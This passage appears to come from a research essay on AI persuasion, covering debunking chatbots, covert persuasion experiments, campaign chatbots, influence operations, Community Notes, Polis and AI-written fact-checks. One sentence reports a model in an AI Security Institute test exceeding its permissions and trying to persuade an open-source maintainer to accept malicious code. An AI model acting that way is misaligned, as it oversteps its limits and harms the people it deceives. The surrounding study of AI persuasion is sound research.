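The debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points in both experiments compared with the debate about pets, and by 5.6 points (Trump) and 6.5 points (Kirk) compared with the fact sheet. The Trump experiment showed some sign of a lasting effect. When a second gunman was caught near Trump two months later, people who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth about the incident would stay hidden. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no clear effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan.

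Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot Trump, Gemini relied less on facts and reasoning than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It spent more time urging caution, asking people what evidence would change their minds, and recommending credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and Gemini's approach in those conversations was closer to its usual one.

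Urging caution is good advice, but it would work just as well against a real plot that nobody had yet uncovered. It therefore fails Tom Davidson's test, mentioned earlier, because it persuades equally well whether or not its conclusion is true. The researchers accept that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies. They also didn't have the AI argue for any of the theories, so we don't know from these experiments whether it would have been equally good at spreading them. Still, we have less reason to expect the truth to have an advantage when evidence is scarce.

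In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini told people that Kirk had not been killed, presumably because its training data predated his death. Instructing the model to say only true things would not have fixed this, since that instruction works only if the model's information is accurate.

### Were the participants too easy to persuade?

The 2026 conspiracy experiments included only people who were unsure. This restriction was reasonable, because convinced believers and convinced sceptics differ in many ways, and comparing attempts to talk believers out of a theory with attempts to talk sceptics into one would not be a fair test. But people with no firm view may have little to test an argument against, so perhaps true claims had no advantage because the participants knew too little. The experiments leave open whether true claims would persuade better among people who had made up their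 minds.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether true claims persuade better than false ones. Participants answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size, and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed some of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned option, right or wrong. The main analysis pools 677 conversations in which the model argued against the participant's answer.

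| Participant's starting confidence | Wrong at first, persuaded of the right answer | Right at first, persuaded of the wrong answer | Truth advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model fitted after the fact, but the pattern is clear. Among people who were unsure, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the correct answer or the wrong one. Among confident people, it was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, mostly because those who were confident and right were harder to mislead than people who were unsure.

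So the objection is partly correct, but the protection is weak. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues took the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. It changed the minds of 42% of those who talked to it. Political beliefs may well be harder to change, because these puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive and nobody's identity depends on them.

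Some of the truth advantage also came from models giving up when they had to argue for a wrong answer. They abandoned their position in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had the right answer. All of these cases involved GPT-4.5. GPT-5, used in the last experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. If that is because newer models follow instructions better, this part of the truth advantage will disappear unless developers train them to refuse, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.2 and conspiracy theories.

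Human persuaders had more trouble than GPT-5 when arguing for falsehoods. In that last experiment, humans won people over 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The larger drop for humans could be due to chance. If the difference is real, then the difficulty of defending lies has partly held them back, and AI makes them easier to defend.

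People also can't easily learn from experience which AI to believe. When people weren't told the right answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them on the next question, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

It is fairly well established that an AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs in people committed to them. Participants in the 2024 study believed their theories, and Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on some of the oldest conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues leave to future work whether an AI can make convinced sceptics doubt their position. For epistemic tools, however, people who are unsure may matter most, because they have the most reason to ask an AI.

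## Do persuasive models change minds outside experiments?

Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI out-persuades expert humans, then wrote that the question was now "how, where, and on whose behalf" it would do so (quoted in Import AI, 2026). The "where" matters because nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money, while people outside a study can ignore the chatbot.

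Many experiments require participants to talk to a chatbot. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), on US defence spending, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and analysed only those who completed at least six interactions. Another 178 dropped out because of too few interactions, connection errors or unfinished questionnaires. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required at least three exchanges. Requiring a conversation is a sensible way to measure its effect, but it can't show how many participants would have chosen to have one.

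Political scientists have long distinguished between receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction, taken from John Zaller's work on public opinion, to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only 2% of those invited do. The average opinion of everyone invited moves by 0.2 points. An advert that moves its viewers by half a point but reaches 60% of the same people moves the average by 0.3 points. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has concentrated on the effect per person and neglected the number of people exposed.

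### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

One way around the problem of getting attention is to hide the persuasion in a chatbot that people already use for other things. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them
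- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation that was openly persuasive.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the answers follow a bell curve, the covert shift would move someone from the middle to ahead of 51% of people, and the shift from the open conversation would move them ahead of 64%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

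A likely reason the covert chatbot failed is that it had few chances to persuade. It argued only when the policy came up, and most people probably don't ask a chatbot about any one economic policy very often. When they did, it had to fit its case into an answer to their question. An open persuader can spend every message on the argument, so it can make far more factual claims. Stubborn participants or an unusually difficult topic can't explain the failure, because the open conversation worked so well.

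We can't tell from the average which of these problems mattered more. If one person in ten had received something as powerful as the open conversation and everyone else had received nothing, the overall shift would have been 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. Or everyone may have been persuaded very slightly. The first possibility is more worrying, because a covert persuader could then be effective on subjects people raise often, such as whom to vote for in the week before an election.

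The size of the gap is also uncertain. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. And if the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people, which is too few to reliably distinguish a shift of 0.034 from zero. But the experiment was easily large enough to detect an effect close to that of the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

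### Few voters answer a campaign's chatbot

In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns could try open persuasion on people who had not signed up for it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used them in his campaign, though he told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI".

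Reaching thousands of voters is easier than getting them to reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand targeted. These figures are the campaign's own count and don't show that the AI put people off, because most people ignore political texts whoever writes them and there was no comparison group that received texts from humans.

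There is some evidence that AI makes the problem worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found that survey respondents in the US and UK judged political outreach more harshly when it was meant to persuade and when it involved AI. Their average willingness to take part in the outreach described was 3.58 out of 7 in the US and 3.80 in the UK. Those scores are only slightly below the midpoint, but it is much easier to say yes in a survey than to answer a text from a campaign.

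People who do reply may be wary. When DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the chatbot became 28% less persuasive and participants pushed back more. In the experiments on AI literacy, a short warning cut the effect by nearly half. During a real election, the other side has a strong incentive to issue such warnings.

The cost of getting attention also limits how much money AI can save. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). A campaign would save about a quarter to a half of the cost of persuading each voter. That is useful, but small given how little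 it costs to generate the text.

### What influence operations use language models for

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a population. Known operations use language models mainly to produce more material. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) lists uses of AI reported over the previous year, including operations that produce content quickly and in many languages. The institute cautions that these examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

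There is little evidence on how many people AI-written persuasion reaches outside experiments, and what there is suggests it reaches few. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT, many of them run from Russia, China and Iran. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that provokes a policy response or violence. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Models have improved greatly in the more than two years since that first report, but better writing doesn't help an operation much if nobody reads its posts.

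A language model can make content cheaper to produce without being more persuasive in each conversation. The laboratory results that cause the most alarm come from conversations in which the model answers a person's objections. A propagandist who uses the same model to write a thousand posts gets a thousand fixed messages that readers can scroll past. The posts may still do harm by making an opinion look more popular than it is, and their low cost may make it worthwhile to target speakers of smaller languages. But this is the old problem of propaganda, now cheaper to produce, and a model can cause it without being exceptionally persuasive.

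Tadepalli gives an example from the United States, where a watchdog group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts opposing export controls and arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which seems plausible, but nobody appears to have measured their effect.

Some other uses on the Institute's list depend much less on mass attention. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. In one of the Institute's own tests, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In these cases, the persuader needs to convince only one person, a recruiter or a maintainer, who has to read messages from strangers as part of the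 job.

### Is the influence missing, or hard to see?

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unrealistically easy. Participants volunteer their attention, perhaps hold their views loosely, and trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Tadepalli adds that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, we should have seen the effects by now. Simon likewise thinks that it is easy to be persuasive but hard to get someone's attention.

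As further evidence, Tadepalli points to the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is a weak test because polls can be wrong for many reasons, including pollsters misjudging who will turn out, and an error of that size could easily hide a modest gain from the adverts. It also tests only the use of AI to produce adverts cheaply, not its use in conversation, where people can argue back.

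The lack of evidence could be due to poor detection. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own systems. A competent group could run an open model on its own computers and never appear in a developer's report. Readers can't be relied on to notice manipulation either. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of persuasive AI avatars, cites research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation.

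Covert persuasion can run for months. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the accounts' comments, reports that moderators and users objected to the secrecy, the invented identities and the demographic profiling only after the experiment had ended. Reddit then banned the accounts. The episode supports the point about detection, but it is weaker evidence on the problem of attention, because people visit this forum to be argued with.

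A large change in public opinion is easier to detect than who is behind it. If AI accounts were moving whole electorates by 10 points, pollsters would notice, even if they couldn't identify the cause. They would probably miss a half-point shift. So the evidence counts strongly against very large effects from campaigns and fake accounts, but hardly at all against small ones.

Assistants that people consult by choice are harder to dismiss, because they already have the audience that campaigns lack. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and that millions turned to them for election information in 2026. Some of the chatbots recommended candidates. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is already paying attention, has chosen the topic, and may well be undecided.

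Kalla's experiment is somewhat reassuring about this danger, because the covert chatbot was ineffective even with a regular audience. But the chatbot argued about one policy that Kalla chose, not whatever question each user was trying to settle. Small effects also matter more for a widely used assistant than for a campaign. If a 1-point shift on a policy question held across 50 million users, it would change the answers of half a million people. The sceptics' case is weakest for an assistant that tilts its answers when voters ask whom to support, which Kalla did not test.

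### Epistemic tools need an audience too

Simon expects the bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill", so they would limit both the benefits and the harms of epistemic tools. The debunking chatbot lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% among people recruited to talk to it. If 2% of believers opened such a tool on their own, and it worked equally well on them, average belief across all believers would fall by 0.4%. The most committed believers are probably the least likely to open it. General warnings about AI persuasion could reduce use further, since they don't help people tell honest tools from dishonest ones.

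Tools that fit into existing habits have a better chance of working outside experiments, as when people ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check a post they have just seen. An honest tool also has an advantage over a covert persuader, which has to wait for its topic to come up and then make its case without revealing its purpose. A fact-checker can be open about its purpose, and someone who has asked for a check wants the facts and will accept a long answer. In Kalla's experiment, only the open conversation changed minds.

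A campaign can be just as open, but few people will seek out its chatbot. The greater risk is that a company gains a large audience with a reliable fact-checker and later changes the tool's instructions. Kalla's covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when one economic policy came up, whereas people ask a popular fact-checker about disputed questions all day.

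## How much can be done without a generative model?

Many epistemic and deliberation tools contain no generative model, meaning a model that writes new text. They retrieve, sort, score or count what people have written, so nobody can instruct them to argue for anything. If such tools worked well enough, the first premise of the dependence argument, that a good epistemic tool needs general language competence, would be false.

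### Finding checkable claims and matching them to old fact-checks

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets out the tasks for a fact-checking software contest, breaks fact-checking into stages: deciding whether a claim deserves checking, gathering evidence and reaching a verdict. In 2026 the organisers added a final stage, writing the article. Software can handle the first stage without generating text. It can also skip the middle stages when it can find an earlier fact-check of the same claim.

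Deciding what to check is a classification problem. Developers train a model to predict whether a text is worth checking, using texts that people have already labelled. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) assembled 123,722 such texts in 16 languages for *MultiCW*. A claim that the COVID-19 vaccine alters people's DNA counts as worth checking because it matters to public health and could change what people do, whereas someone's remark that they feel better after their vaccination does not.

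The best classifier, a small model called mDeBERTa, labelled 92% of the test texts correctly. It scored 97% on formal writing, 87.5% on informal posts, and 87% overall in four languages absent from its training data. The best of 15 generative models, which were given instructions but not trained on the dataset, scored 79%. Those models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which prompted models matched trained classifiers on most datasets. Even so, this task clearly doesn't require a large generative model.

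The 92% figure probably overstates how well the classifier would work in practice. All the formal texts labelled as not worth checking came from Wikipedia, so a model could do well on them just by recognising an encyclopedia's style. Also, half of the test texts were worth checking, a far higher share than on social media. Suppose 5% of posts are worth checking, and the classifier is right 87.5% of the time both on those posts and on the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag 44 of the 50 worth checking and 119 of the other 950. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged posts would not be worth checking, though a fact-checker would have 163 posts to read instead of 1,000.

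The next job, claim matching, works like a search engine that compares meanings:

1. A model called an encoder converts every claim in a database of fact-checks into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The encoder converts the new post in the same way.
3. The software returns the claims whose numbers are closest to the post's.
4. A person decides whether any of them is really the same claim.

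*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which teams searched about 270,000 fact-checked claims for ones that matched social media posts. A system succeeded on a post if its first ten results included a correct match. One entrant, described in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), used only encoders with fewer than 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. *Duluth at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a system with no language model, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight.

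| System | Success when post and claim share a language | Success across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 96% | 86% |
| Encoder built from a generative model | 94% | 82% |
| Small encoders only | 92% | 80% |
| Standard keyword search | 81% | 60% |
| Duluth's word weights | 69% | did not enter |

*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) describes phone numbers to which people in India can forward suspicious messages. If a fact-checker has already covered the claim, the sender gets the fact-check immediately.

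But every test post in the contest had a match in the database, which is often not true of real posts. *Semi-automated Fact-checking in Portuguese* (2025) reports a search of Google's fact-check database for the items in three Portuguese datasets. The search returned at least one result for 58.8% of the items in one dataset, 4.8% in another and 0.7% in the third. The search tool may have missed some matches, but a claim nobody has checked has no match to find. Old answers may not be reused much either. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) grouped similar messages among 49,422 submissions to three WhatsApp tiplines, and 78% of the groups contained a single item.

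Matching is also of little use for confirming that something is true, because fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. Of the 214,646 claims analysed in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false and only 4.3% true. Yet *Fact-check?* (2026) found that roughly half of the posts users questioned were accurate. A matching tool can lower belief in false claims but rarely raise belief in true ones, which limits how much it can improve discernment. Users may also take a missing match as a sign that a claim is true, when it usually means that no one has checked it.

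### How Community Notes finds agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, relies on volunteers instead of professionals. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses bridging, which means ranking content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp would decide which notes count as helpful.

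The algorithm predicts each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + (f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>)

- μ is the global mean, a baseline for all ratings.
- i<sub>u</sub> is the rater term, which is high for people who find most notes helpful.
- i<sub>n</sub> is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note once the formula has accounted for everything else.
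- f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> are viewpoint factors for the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

The algorithm has only the ratings, with no information about raters' politics. It adjusts all the terms together until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. This method is called matrix factorisation because it explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column. The single viewpoint scale it finds usually corresponds to left and right. The fitting also penalises large values, with weights of 0.15 for the note term and 0.03 for the viewpoint factors (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). Because the penalty on the note term is heavier, the algorithm attributes most of a note's support to viewpoint when either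 could explain it.

X shows a note publicly only if its note term exceeds a threshold, still typically 0.40 according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Truong and colleagues give the same figure and add that the note's viewpoint factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

To see the effect, suppose the global mean is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and raters have viewpoints of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Three notes receive these ratings:

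| Note | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | Overall approval | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 83% | 0.25 | No |
| B | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.47 | Yes |
| C | 100 of 100 | nobody rated it | 100% | 0.13 | No |

With the raters' terms fixed, finding a note's terms means fitting a straight line to its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint factor, and the height at the centre minus the global mean is the note term. For note A, the line falls from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so its height at the centre is 0.5 and the note term is 0.3. For note B, the line is flat at 0.8, which gives a note term of 0.6. The penalties then reduce these terms to 0.25 and 0.47. Note C has ratings only from the left, so many different lines fit equally well. The penalties favour a steep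 line, which attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, and another thousand left-wing ratings would hardly change the result.

The notes that are shown on posts seem to be good. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, cite two studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

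Coverage and speed are much worse. Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 reached the public, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have seen it. One study they cite found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, some notes stall because they attract too few raters, and others because they get enough ratings but not enough agreement. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings and that 54% of stalled notes have fewer. The other 46% had enough ratings and still didn't qualify. Some presumably deserved to fail, but an accurate note will also stay hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

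### How Polis maps a debate

Polis applies bridging to a whole discussion. Taiwan used this open-source deliberation tool to gather opinions on how to regulate Uber, as Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recount. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present it as a way to scale up deliberation by mapping opinions. It works like this:

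1. Participants write short comments on a topic and vote on one another's, choosing agree, disagree or pass.
2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. Many cells stay empty because, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* explains, many participants never see many of the comments.
3. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the two directions along which voting records differ most. These become the axes of a map, on which people who vote alike land close together.
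4. A clustering method divides the map into groups. It places a few centres, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The software tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates people most clearly, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *K-means*.
5. The software scores each comment by how well it does in every group.

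The score in the last step, group-informed consensus, starts from the share of voters in each group who agree with the comment. To avoid reading too much into a handful of votes, Polis smooths this share to (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), so two agreeing votes out of two count as 75% instead of 100%. It then multiplies the smoothed shares together. Suppose a discussion has one group of 800 people and another of 200, and everyone votes on two comments:

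| Comment | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 760 (95%) | 20 (10%) | 78% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Second | 520 (65%) | 130 (65%) | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

The first comment would easily win a vote, but the second scores four times as high. Multiplying the groups' shares gives the small group as much influence as the large one, because a share near zero in either group brings the product close to zero.

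Whether that is fair depends on what the groups represent, which depends on the clustering method. A comment with 65% support in every group would score 0.42 if the software found two groups and 0.27 if it found three. Bridging can also reward comments that most people in each group don't support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine one statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve, and another that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. The second counts as more bridging, and it would also get the higher Polis score (0.105 against 0.08). Organisers who present the top-scoring comments as what the public wants should therefore check the raw percentages, and remember that the map covers only those who chose to take part.

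### Pooling forecasts

Forecasts are easier to combine because they are already numbers. The obvious method is to average the probabilities, but this treats a move from 98% to 99% as equal to a move from 50% to 51%, even though the first halves the chance that the event won't happen. Averaging log-odds avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 90% gives odds of 9. Averaging log-odds means taking the logarithm of each forecaster's odds, averaging the logarithms, and converting the result back to a probability.

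If one forecaster says 50% and another says 90%, their odds are 1 and 9. Averaging the logarithms of these odds gives pooled odds of 3, or 75%, while a simple average of the probabilities gives 70%. If the second forecaster says 99% instead, the log-odds method gives 91% and the simple average 74.5%. Confident forecasters therefore get more influence under the log-odds method, which helps when their confidence is justified and hurts when they are overconfident. A forecast of 100% has infinite log-odds and would override everyone else's, so people who pool forecasts this way usually cap extreme answers.

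Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that a perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores below zero. The pooled forecast is then mathematically guaranteed to score no worse than the forecasters' average score. In the first example, the two forecasters' scores average −0.40 if the event happens and −1.50 if it doesn't, while the pooled forecast scores −0.29 or −1.39. It may still score worse than the best forecaster, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

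Pooling doesn't account for how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. If they read the same article, their combined forecast should be 70%. If they found independent evidence of equal strength, it should be about 84%. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't distinguish these cases. People who pool forecasts sometimes adjust for this by moving the result away from 50% by an amount they estimate from past questions, but someone who could ask the forecasters for their reasons would do better.

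Prediction markets pool forecasts through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of around 60%. A trader who believes the probability is 75% expects to gain 15 cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up. Markets update quickly and reward people for bringing in new information, but they need enough traders, and the price doesn't show why traders hold their views.

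### Do these tools persuade anyone?

Unlike the persuasive chatbots, these tools cannot answer an objection or reply with a stream of facts. This makes them safer, but the people who write their inputs can still persuade readers. A Community Note, for example, is a short argument, and if it leads people to repost less, it has persuaded them, even if it is entirely true.

The software influences which arguments people see. Community Notes selects from a pool of drafts, as the reward model did in the persuasion experiments, but its test is much better because raters from both sides have to judge a note helpful. Writers can still learn what passes that test. In June 2026 a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed, and Miller and colleagues had trained one of that writer's models on what raters had found helpful. A tool with no generative model can therefore supply training data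 for one.

Raters can also cheat. Selvam and colleagues found that a small coordinated group could make some lower-quality notes appear to have support from both sides. X has since added a check that recalculates scores using only the ratings it asked contributors for. Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, dishonest raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes they targeted. The share of dishonest raters needed ranged from 5 to 20%, depending on how polarised the other raters were.

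Simulated raters may not behave like real ones, but organised down-voting does happen. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note was already public, and it lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal was responsible, but the journalists found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and a second one. A successful campaign of this kind manipulates readers without writing anything for them, by hiding a correction and making the outcome look like honest disagreement.

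### Encoders and the jobs that are left over

Some of these tools use no language model. Pooling forecasts is arithmetic, and both Polis and the core of Community Notes work from votes without processing the text. Claim detection and matching do depend on language models, and may already be built on the same base models as persuasive systems.

Small encoders such as mDeBERTa have a similar internal design to generative models and also learn from huge amounts of ordinary text. But they typically learn by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones instead of continuing a passage. They output a list of numbers or a label, so although they encode a good deal about language, they are of little use for writing a persuasive reply.

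The distinction between generative and non-generative tools is less clear among the stronger matching systems. Peng and colleagues report that the fourth-placed team in the same-language contest used an encoder built from Gemma 2, Google's open generative model. The third-placed team used Qwen2.5, a generative model with 72 billion parameters, to reorder its search results. Both systems rely on models that could also be used to persuade, but developers could easily do without them. In the table above, the entrant that used only small encoders was about two percentage points behind the Gemma-based system. Using Gemma for matching also doesn't make persuasion any easier, because anyone can already download it.

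Some tasks need more than retrieving, sorting and counting. A matching tool can't help on the first day of a rumour, or answer a particular believer's version of a conspiracy theory, as the debunking chatbot could. Polis can find the most widely acceptable comment among those people have typed, but it can't write a better compromise. According to Revel and Pénigaud, its co-founder Colin Megill has said that moderating and reporting on conversations takes a lot of work. Bridging can't detect a misleading selection of true facts unless enough raters notice it.

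All of these jobs require reading unfamiliar material and writing something new. People do this well in the best notes and fact-checks, but the 26-hour delay and the missing matches show how far demand exceeds the time they have.

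## Do AI-written fact-checks work?

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes. By June 2026, one of these systems was writing more than half of the notes X showed, so language models already do much of the work that volunteers had no time for. The accuracy of the notes is harder to judge, because most of the evidence measures how people rate them.

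### How an AI writer produces a note

For Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, two researchers at MIT built an AI writer, ran it on X and published its code. It works like this:

1. X supplies posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading. The software collects each post's text and date, its images or video stills, and any post it quotes or replies to.
2. Grok 4 Fast, a model that can search the web and X, looks for evidence. Its instructions ask for sources from across the political spectrum.
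3. A second model, GPT-5-mini, reads the evidence and decides whether to write a note. It turned down 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7% because there was too little evidence.
4. GPT-5-mini writes the note, which averages 36 words, and adds links to its sources.
5. Software checks that the links work and that the note is short enough. A small classifier supplied by X then predicts whether raters will think the note addresses the claim without adding opinion.

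Only the fourth step needs fluent writing, and not much of it. Searching for and weighing evidence require a model that can understand unfamiliar text. In practice, that means using the same general models, but they don't need to be good at winning arguments to do this work.

Getting good evidence also seems to be a bigger obstacle than writing good prose. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims already rated by the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models had to choose the same one of six labels as PolitiFact, a task that better prose would not have helped with. They struggled, even with reasoning and web search, but did better when the researchers gave them curated evidence. The test was demanding, since the line between neighbouring labels is a matter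 of judgement.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the researchers compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. X labels AI notes, so the raters could see which notes were AI-written. The researchers grouped the raters by the viewpoint factors that X's ranking algorithm estimates from their past ratings.

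| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI notes rated not helpful | Human notes rated not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 68% | 18% | 29% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% | 8% | 18% |
| Right | 73% | 67% | 24% | 29% |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human notes on average, though the gap was only about 6 points among right-leaning raters. But only 13.07% of the AI notes reached helpful status, which makes a note public, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The AI notes were also less likely to be given the official status of not helpful (1.12% against 4.13%). A large majority of both kinds received neither status.

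The AI notes probably did worse on helpful status because they arrived late. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Early notes get more attention, and the human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. The ranking algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a late note may never appear even if the people who rated it liked it.

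When Li and Bakker allowed for this, the gap closed. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, 29.4% of the AI notes and 28.8% of the human notes reached helpful status. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes did.

After these corrections, the two kinds of note are about equal, so the AI notes' advantage is smaller than the table seems to show. Volunteers who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. In another analysis, which gave every post equal weight, the AI note had the higher score in only 46% of pairs. The safest conclusion is that raters found this system's notes about as helpful as volunteers' notes on the same posts, or slightly more helpful.

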